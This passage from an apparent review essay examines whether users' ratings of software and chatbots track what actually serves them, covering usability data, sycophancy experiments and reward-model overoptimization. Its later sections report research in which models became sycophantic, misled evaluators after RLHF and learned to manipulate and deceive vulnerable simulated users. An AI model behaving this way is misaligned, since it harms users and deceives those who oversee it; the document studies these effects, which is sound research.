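When Sauro and Lewis used ratings from the end of the test, their results were close to those of Hornbæk and Law, whose studies had mostly asked for satisfaction once or twice per participant. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from when the researchers asked and what they asked about. After a task, researchers typically ask whether users are satisfied with the time it took. At the end of a test, they may ask whether users would like to use the system frequently, and the answers could depend on the brand or on past experience with customer support. Raghavan and Perlman (2000), in *The Difference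 of Preference versus Performance Can Differ*, also found that the gap between preference and performance may depend on whether people give ratings at the time or in retrospect.

The tasks differed too. Sauro and Lewis's were mostly office jobs with a clear end, such as installing paper in a printer, and 98 percent of their data sets recorded whether people finished, compared with 21 percent of Hornbæk and Law's studies. Hornbæk and Law's studies included writing essays and computer code, where someone can finish on time and be happy with poor work. Mistakes along the way, like opening the wrong menu, slow people down and annoy them, but they may not notice a mistake in the finished product. The type of measure apparently mattered here, since Hornbæk and Law found no significant effect of task complexity.

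The correlation between satisfaction and completion also depends on how researchers average their data. Sauro and Lewis found a correlation of 0.42 when they used each user's individual attempts, and 0.68 when they averaged each task's ratings and completion rates over all users. Averaging over users mostly cancels out the differences between generous and grudging raters, so hard tasks stand out as both disliked and often unfinished. The 0.51 in the table is an average over seven ways of grouping the data.

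The task averages are the right figures for deciding which part of a program to fix. A developer learning from one person's rating of one answer can expect a figure closer to 0.42, and probably lower if the user can't easily tell whether the answer is right. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply has the advantage of coming right after the task, but users often can't tell whether a legal citation is real, whereas they can see whether a printer has paper.

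Even these correlations partly reflect who the users are. With almost any design, someone who is good with computers will tend to finish her tasks and enjoy the program, while a beginner may do neither. A rating that correlates with users' interests can also be a bad target for a developer to maximize, as the invented chatbot in the previous section illustrated.

### Failing a task and giving it full marks

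In *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, Sauro later analysed 19,576 attempts at 677 tasks from an enlarged version of the database to see what a correlation of this size means for individual ratings. Users failed about 29 percent of the time, and after 14 percent of those failures they gave the task the highest possible ease rating. After about a third of the failures, they gave a rating of roughly 70 percent of the maximum or higher.

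| | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All attempts | 71% |
| Attempts with the highest rating | 83% |
| Attempts with the lowest rating | 22% |

Sauro concluded that extreme ratings are a decent guide to whether users succeeded, but in these tests the lowest rating was much stronger evidence of failure than the highest rating was of success. Without knowing the rating, one would estimate an attempt's chance of success at 71 percent. The highest rating raises that estimate by only 12 points, while the lowest reduces it by 49.

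Sauro thought a major reason for high ratings after failures was that users didn't realize they had failed. For example, an employee who enters her mileage in the wrong box and sees a confirmation page can be satisfied until her claim is returned. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this error, because other users who make the same mistake will also be satisfied.

In *performance vs preference*, the consultancy Research Collective describes an extreme case from its own work. It tested two versions of a report that presented scores in charts. Every user preferred the second version because of its looks and the type of chart, but when asked what it showed, nobody could explain it correctly. This is an anecdote from a company that sells such tests, but it is plausible, because people can judge the look of a chart without understanding it.

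### Guessing satisfaction from what people write

Most people who use a chatbot never rate its answers, so researchers have tried to infer their satisfaction from what they type next. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to pick out the user messages that came directly after such an answer, which made up 17.8 percent of the 824 user messages.

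Each program ranked the messages by how likely they were to come from a dissatisfied user. Saito and colleagues scored each program by roughly the share of top-ranked messages that did come from dissatisfied users, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. Random guessing would score 17.8 percent and a perfect program 100 percent. The best program scored 33.2 percent, nearly twice as good as chance, but on average about two of every three messages it flagged would be false alarms.

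It is also unclear how much the program learned from users' reactions. A small model that saw only the chatbot's answer, without the user's reply, scored 32.0 percent. GPT-5.1, a much larger model that was not trained on these conversations, scored higher with the user's message than with the answer, but still only about 26 percent. Messages from one conversation could also appear in both the training and the test data, which may have made the task somewhat easier than it would be with new users.

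The examples help explain the low scores. One person asked for an Instagram profile for a watch shop and then typed "SHORTER", which is fairly easy to read as a complaint. Another, who wanted unusual uses for a brick, asked for ten more and then five more. The user had marked the ten as unsatisfactory, though a reader could mistake the request for five more for enthusiasm. In a small set of Japanese conversations, someone told the chatbot it had misidentified the television programme they meant, but had not marked the answer as dissatisfying. In English, some methods did better when they could compare a message with the same user's previous one. They did not clearly gain from this in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, but with only 6 to 26 conversations per language, the difference could easily be chance.

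Language models are also bad at predicting satisfaction with longer work. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that infers a scientist's interests from her chosen papers and writes reports to suit her. It did better than most of its rivals in tests with simulated users and AI graders. In 90-minute interviews, 21 real users were satisfied with 73 percent of what the assistant produced, but they pointed out nine kinds of fault that the automated tests had missed, such as overstating what a user knew or drifting away from her question. When AI graders were asked to predict these users' ratings, they never did better than always guessing the more common rating.

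Twenty-one people is a small sample, and other graders might do better. But few researchers would find out, because studies with real users are rare. Balepur and colleagues found them in only two of 31 papers on personalization at a leading language-technology conference in 2025.

Predictions of satisfaction are somewhat more accurate when a company has more information, as in the study of AI overviews in web search, where the best system's predictions correlated with users' ratings at 0.46. A company might use predictions this accurate in place of ratings for tasks like those in Sauro and Lewis's tests. If the predictions were related to success only through satisfaction, they would correlate with success at 0.46 × 0.51, or 0.23. If the ratings being predicted were more like those given at the end of a test, the correlation would be 0.46 × 0.24, or 0.11, and the predictions would account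 for about 1 percent of the variation in whether people succeeded.

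## Controlled experiments: do people prefer what serves them best?

The correlations from usability tests partly reflect differences between users. Experimenters can avoid this by randomly assigning people to different systems, which spreads skilled users evenly across the groups. If the better-liked system also leaves its users better off, their preference was a good guide. A developer choosing between two versions of a product faces the same comparison.

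### Two tests with office software

In *User evaluations of IS as surrogates for objective performance* (2000), Goodhue, Klein and March found almost no research that explicitly tested users' evaluations of information systems against objective measures of performance. In their own experiment, on software that people have to use, they measured performance directly and asked participants about task-technology fit, which Goodhue had earlier proposed as a better measure than general satisfaction. Users' evaluations were significantly related to one measure of performance but not to the other.

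That is a weak result for a carefully validated questionnaire about what ought to matter. Goodhue and his co-authors suggested that the link might be stronger when users receive feedback on their performance. A clerk who never learns that her figures were wrong has no reason to rate the software lower.

Yuthas and colleagues had participants in a laboratory study manage inventory with a computerized accounting system, and varied the feedback they received. Satisfaction and use were both related to the quality of participants' decisions, but too weakly for either to be used as a measure of it. Changes in feedback and task complexity also affected the three measures differently. A firm might therefore improve its managers' decisions and see little change in their satisfaction.

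Both studies used checked outcomes to judge what served users best, because researchers can score an inventory decision. People now ask chatbots many questions whose answers are much harder to score, such as whether they owe a friend an apology.

### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when an AI takes the user's side in a personal conflict. They first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The 11,587 prompts came in three sets:

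- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which had received the verdict that they did. The models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.
- 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as lying about when one had sent some documents. The models endorsed these 47 percent of the time.
- 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. People endorsed the asker's action 39 percent of the time, and the models did so considerably more often.

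Cheng and colleagues' headline figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. This is presumably a gap in percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero. It was zero because the study used only posts that the forum had condemned, so the models could not have scored lower than people on these posts. For the other two sets, the rates cover only replies that explicitly took a side. A typical model did so on 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements.

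The main evidence on users' interests comes from three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four dilemmas. The forum had found the poster at fault in all four, but participants did not know this. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma and rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologizing or changing their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their past over eight turns with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

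The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version in each experiment, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined, varying the tone | Imagined, varying the stated source | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
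| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In all three experiments, people gave higher ratings to the version that made them less willing to repair the relationship. The effects on judgment were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a dilemma they have just read. Participants in those chats who talked to the sycophantic AI still felt about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends. A company comparing the two versions by user ratings would have chosen the sycophantic one.

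Cheng and colleagues also found that a warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the effect came from what the reply endorsed. In the second experiment, participants thought less of a reply when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Replies had a stronger effect on those who considered the adviser objective. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

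People often described the sycophantic AI as "objective" or "fair", partly because its replies can sound like analysis without telling users they were right. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user asked whether it was wrong to have spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

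### What the quarrel experiments leave open

The experiments used different standards for what served participants' interests. For the imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues could use the judgment of outsiders, who had found the person in the wrong. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, so the researchers used participants' willingness to repair the relationship. More willingness is often good, but someone whose friend has been exploiting her may be right not to apologize.

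Cheng and colleagues also compared the sycophantic AI only with a critical one. They left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval. It is therefore unclear how much the sycophantic AI hardened people's views and how much the critical one softened them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people that compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. A single conversation with the sycophantic AI about a conflict did not lead people to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone isn't the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that some of the difference in Cheng's experiments came from the critical AI.

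A third limit is that Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the conversation. Their closest measure of behavior was the letters that participants wrote to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent of letters in the non-sycophantic condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent in the sycophantic condition. The researchers did not follow participants to see whether they apologized in real life or how the quarrels ended. They also asked participants whether they would use the AI again, but did not observe whether they did.

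In July 2026, *Science* published a comment by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepted that the experiments established a causal link and wrote that sycophancy is a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences. But Meng questioned the human baseline, because highly rated online remarks may not reflect how people talk in real life, where "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng added that making AI less sycophantic could make it seem less empathetic and less usable.

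In their response, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single baseline is right, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had used the judgments of people with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as a neutral outside source. Their findings also held with crowdworkers' judgments as the baseline, but the researchers left open how the models would compare with the user's own friends.

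The dispute affects the interpretation of the 49 percent figure much more than that of the three experiments. If friends flatter one another as much as chatbots do, chatbots are not unusually flattering, but people may still be less willing to apologize after talking to either. Meng's point about usability is harder to answer, since an adviser can't help people who find it cold and stop using it.

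In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warning labels with 2,610 people who discussed real conflicts with a chatbot. Telling them that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Telling them that it might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it and made it seem less objective, but did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Ratings can therefore get worse while the effect on the user stays the same, so a company that judged the label by users' trust might wrongly conclude that it protected them.

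### Practice scores and exam scores

School mathematics has right answers, and an exam taken without help can test what a student has learned. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a tutor version that had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers, and some with only books and notes. All the students then sat an exam without AI.

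| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | about the same |

Students who used the ordinary chatbot did better while they had it but worse after they lost it, apparently because many had asked it for solutions. They did not think they had learned less than the others. Students with the tutor version thought they had done better on the exam, though they scored about the same as students without AI.

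Students judged the effect of both versions of the AI too favourably. Practice scores, which a company could easily record, would also have been misleading, because both versions raised them and neither raised exam scores. A teacher who used practice scores to choose between the two versions would still have picked the better one, since students with the tutor version scored higher in both practice and the exam. The scores would have misled her only if she concluded that either version was better than books and notes.

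The exam measures what students can do alone. If they will always have an AI available, a higher score with its help may matter more to them. But the lessons were meant to teach mathematics, and a student who can't tell that she has learned less can't decide whether the trade is worthwhile.

### Programmers' sense of their own speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested whether professionals notice if a tool saves them time, which is easier to observe than learning. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), they recruited 16 experienced programmers and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI. The tasks came from large software projects that the programmers already knew well.

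Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent. On a task that takes two hours without AI, this would mean spending about 2 hours 23 minutes and believing it had taken about 1 hour 36 minutes.

The study judged the AI tool by how long programmers took to finish a task. Perceived speed isn't quite the same as satisfaction, but a programmer who thinks a tool saves time will probably rate it well. The result fits Hornbæk and Law's finding that people's impressions of how quickly they worked were not reliably related to their actual speed. It also shows that people can misjudge lost time even when the loss is fully visible to them. Most of the programmers kept using the tool after the study. They may have found the work less tiring with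 it, which could have made it worth the extra minutes.

The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is no longer a guide to how AI affects programmers' work. In a follow-up METR reported in February 2026, returning participants took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers liked using AI so much that they held back tasks they did not want to do without it, which removed some of the tasks where it might have helped most.

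In later studies, AI's effect on programmers' output also depends on how output is measured. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they proposed doubled, and no larger a share were later reversed. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a rise of up to 180 percent in coding activity and only 30 percent in software releases, with no matching increase in downloads. Programmers may be right that they are writing more code, but their employers' customers may see much less of a difference.

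### Personal advice, followed up later

A chatbot's advice can also affect people after the conversation ends. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, careers or relationships. When the researchers contacted them again two weeks later, 75 percent said they had followed the advice. The rate was still 60 percent when the problem was severe or the stakes were high, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*.

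*People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports that most participants acted on the advice, but that it had no significant long-term benefit for their well-being compared with casual conversation. The advice may still have been good, since general well-being is a blunt measure of one conversation. A person can get a sensible suggestion about a job application without feeling any happier two weeks later. But willingness to act on advice is often a sign of confidence in it, and in this trial that willingness did not come with a measurable gain in well-being.

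Cheng's experiments left open whether an intention formed in a chat can outlast it. Participants in the trial reported what they had done since the conversation, and their answers suggest that it can. But these were still self-reports, and following an AI's suggestion isn't the same as giving up on an apology.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied repeated use. In their longest experiment, 1,364 people either had no AI or were asked to hold 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where uncritical support could do some harm. People with the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the neutral AI.

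After three weeks, however, they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent about as much time with other people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues think that the AI's effortless understanding made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. The difference is small, and the researchers had treated this measure as exploratory. They found no effect on intellectual humility, or on how well participants felt other people understood them.

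In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles and chose one to continue with. About 55 percent picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Some may have chosen sensibly, because people sometimes want company more than advice, but a developer who recorded only their choices would not know which they had wanted.

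### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested AI that behaves as though it wants a relationship with the user. Such an AI jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows a personal interest in the user. The researchers varied this behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to or subtracted from a language model's internal calculations, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to intensely warm.

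In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were assigned to one of these versions and asked to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants in the main trial rated the relationship-seeking versions on average 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful.

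The relationship-seeking AI was 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, because people were tiring of the warm versions and starting to like the cold ones more. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the brief, one-off judgments typically used in training overestimate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run.

Attachment developed differently. Participants reported more sadness when conversations with the relationship-seeking AI ended, and this increased over the month. They also became more interested in having AI companions in future. Kirk and colleagues borrow from addiction research the distinction between liking an experience and wanting to continue it. About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking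 version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

The researchers judged benefit by psychological health after a month, using established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. Relationship-seeking AI made no detectable difference on any of these measures. Its estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The political conversations may have done some good, since people who had emotional conversations ended up about as well off as those who had a single conversation a month earlier. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

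For the average participant, then, the more appealing AI was neither better nor measurably worse. Any harm would be in the time and attachment people give to something that does little for them. This could easily be missed in engagement data, because someone who likes an AI less but wants it more may well keep using it.

### When people preferred the more useful system

The clearest case of agreement comes from an experiment by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann. They explained its results with the theoretical model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which users discount flattery they expect. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions drawn from a pool of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give to a stranger or how much tax someone owed. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided without help, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one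 instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, and 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people leaning in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. The extra-sycophantic chatbot had almost no effect on the gap between the two groups. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent predicted that the ordinary chatbot would move the groups further apart, as should have happened if users had taken what it said at face value.

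There is no correct amount to give to a stranger, so coming closer together isn't a benefit in itself. But some of the tasks did have right answers, and on these the ordinary chatbot made people's answers more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. The extra-sycophantic version mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. Users also rated it slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on a five-point scale, and were marginally less likely to choose it for a later task.

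Users preferred the chatbot that gave better information, but the margins were so small that a company would need thousands of ratings to notice them. Users also judged reasonably well when to consult an AI. They asked for one more often when a task had a correct answer, and they tended to find the conversation more useful when they had asked for it.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports a case where people disliked a more candid AI and it did not measurably help them. The study compared four versions of one model: an "objective" version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, a mildly sycophantic version, a strongly sycophantic version, and a default with no such instructions. On a standard truthfulness test in which a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the objective version ended up right 82 percent of the time, the default 60 percent and the strongly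 sycophantic version 9 percent.

Among 200 people who discussed political questions with one of the four versions, average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the default. Another 198 people wrote emails and revised them with the AI's feedback. Those with the objective version added the most words, about 15 on average compared with 9 for the default, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The emails were short complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, which may have been too easy to write for better criticism to matter. The results don't show that people preferred wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on different questions from the ones their participants discussed.

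### Comparing the conditions

These experiments seem to conflict on whether people like sycophancy, but much of the conflict comes from differences in what they compared. In Cheng's experiments, people preferred an AI that supported them to one that disapproved of them. In Ibrahim and Hafner's, they preferred a supportive AI to a neutral one. Two other studies compared more sycophantic chatbots with an ordinary one, which already agreed with users a good deal. Naveed and Fain's participants liked the more sycophantic versions no better, and Conlon and Schwardmann's liked them slightly less. Kirk's participants likewise preferred moderate warmth to the most intense warmth.

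Liking therefore seems to rise with agreement or warmth up to a point and then level off or fall. A developer who maximized liking would probably not produce the most flattering model possible. But the amount of agreement users like most is not necessarily the most useful, and it may be far too much for someone who has wronged a friend.

Whether agreement does harm depends partly on what information the AI can add. A chatbot helping with a tax calculation can supply facts even while flattering the user. When the user describes a quarrel, the chatbot has only one side of the story, and the missing information is often the other person's view, which sycophantic replies tend to leave out. It also matters whether participants make a decision during the experiment, as Conlon and Schwardmann's did, or only say what they intend to do. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of problem using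 the same chatbots and measures, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributes.

Feedback may also matter, as Goodhue and his co-authors suspected. Unlike a programmer, who could have looked at a clock, the students could not have known how much they had learned until they saw their exam results. An experimenter could test this by showing half the students their results before asking them to rate the chatbot. If those students' ratings followed exam scores more closely, a developer could get better evidence from the same users by asking later.

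## Training experiments: what models learn from approval

The experiments on users compared finished systems. Researchers who want to find out what approval does to a model have to train it on people's judgments, or use those judgments to select its answers, and then check the result against a standard not used in training. Studies from 2022 to 2024 found that answers can get worse while their scores improve, and that training a model this way can leave people worse at spotting its errors. In 2026 two groups questioned how much of chatbots' flattery comes from human preferences.

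### How far developers can push a reward model

Developers want to know how hard they can optimize against a reward model before the answers start to get worse. Measuring this with people is expensive, because every stage of training needs a new round of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimized a language model against one of these smaller models, the proxy, and measured how the gold score changed.

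They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas described the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

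Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The constant α reflects how much the first steps help, and β how quickly the proxy's errors take over. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score changes like this:

| Answers to choose from, n | 1 | 4 | 16 | 150 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
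|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance moved, d | 0 | 0.80 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Gold score | 0 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

In this example, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 60,000 is hardly better than the one with the highest proxy score out of four. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then found that it also fit results up to n = 60,000.

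Larger proxies and more comparisons made the decline less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

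If the proxy's errors had been independent of quality and followed a bell curve, the gold score would have kept rising, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case. It fell, so the errors did not meet both conditions. Gao and colleagues mainly suspected that optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons as the model changes. By their formula, dividing the same distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. This agrees with what Christiano and colleagues found with Pong.

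The gold model stands in for people, but it can't be fooled the way they can. If raters tend to approve a convincing mistake, a gold model trained on their choices will score the mistake as a success. Gao and colleagues called this the main limitation of their work. Their curve shows the damage from copying human judgments imperfectly, and any damage from the judgments themselves would be additional.

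Later work extended the curve to methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimization and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer should let a model move from its starting point when its reward model was trained on a given number of comparisons.

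### Raters and convincing mistakes

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all sycophantic. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. To test whether people's choices reward sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, including which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then used a statistical model to predict from these labels which answer people had picked.

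Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. When a user is wrong, training on preferences like these rewards a model both for agreeing and for telling the truth.

Optimizing against such preferences also had mixed results. Sharma and colleagues used the preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) behind Claude 2 to select the best of up to 32 answers. Selecting from more answers reduced sycophancy on two of their tests, which measured how often the model adopted a user's wrong answer and how often it repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 using the same preference model, the model repeated mistakes about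 poems' authors more often and became more likely to praise arguments that users said they liked. Adding a request for truthful answers before each conversation led the preference model to select consistently less sycophantic answers.

For a harder test, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers agreeing with each one. The preference model scored these above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually favoured a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these beliefs, and the researchers had blocked them from looking anything up, so the sycophantic answers probably persuaded them rather than flattered them, though such answers may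 do both to users who hold the belief.

Training can make this problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes tests on question answering and programming, where the researchers knew which answers were right. After RLHF, evaluators approved a larger share of the model's answers, but the answers were not necessarily correct more often. On the programming task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent, only slightly better than chance. They accepted many more wrong answers as correct, often with complete confidence on question answering, but more typically with 75 percent confidence on programming.

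These evaluators were right about 69 percent of the time before the model was trained, which a developer might have thought good enough. But training on approval changed the answers they had to judge, and their accuracy fell to about 54 percent. One would expect this pattern from Lang and colleagues' model of raters who can't see everything. The fault seems to lie in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself, because a model trained on a better reward misled people far less often when it was wrong.

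### Training on users who can be manipulated

Paid raters have some distance from the conversations they judge because they didn't take part in them. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when the reward comes from the person the model is talking to. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled ordinary chatbot use. The models reliably learned extreme ways of earning good feedback, including manipulation and deception.

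Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating everyone else properly. An invented example shows why training would favour this. Suppose that encouraging a reckless plan raises a vulnerable user's rating by 0.4 and lowers anyone else's by 0.3. Encouraging everybody would lower the average rating by 0.29. Encouraging only the vulnerable 2 percent would raise it by 0.008, and training can reinforce a behaviour for even that small a gain if the model can identify vulnerable users from the conversation. A company that tested the finished model on a hundred typical users might see two bad conversations or none.

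Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward manipulation or how easily a model could recognize them. It shows what a model can learn if such people exist and their approval is the reward. OpenAI trained a GPT-4o update partly on thumbs ratings and soon withdrew it. That update flattered users in general, which is a cruder failure than singling out vulnerable ones.

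### Three models, stage by stage

By 2026 many researchers assumed that preference training causes sycophancy, often citing Sharma and colleagues. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that hardly anyone had compared its effect with that of the two earlier training stages: predicting text, which produces a base model, and imitating example answers (instruction tuning). Developers seldom publish the model from each stage, but they have for SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

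Yang and colleagues ran three tests on every version. In the first, the model answers mathematical and medical questions and then faces increasingly elaborate objections, ending with an invented research paper. This test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer. In the second, users describe themselves and their opinions and ask which side of an argument the model supports. A score of 50 percent would be neutral. The third covers requests for advice and personal conflicts, and measures how often a reply comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

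| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
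| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the instruction-tuned model's sycophancy score was at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues concluded that preference training plays a secondary role in sycophancy, most of which comes from the earlier stages.

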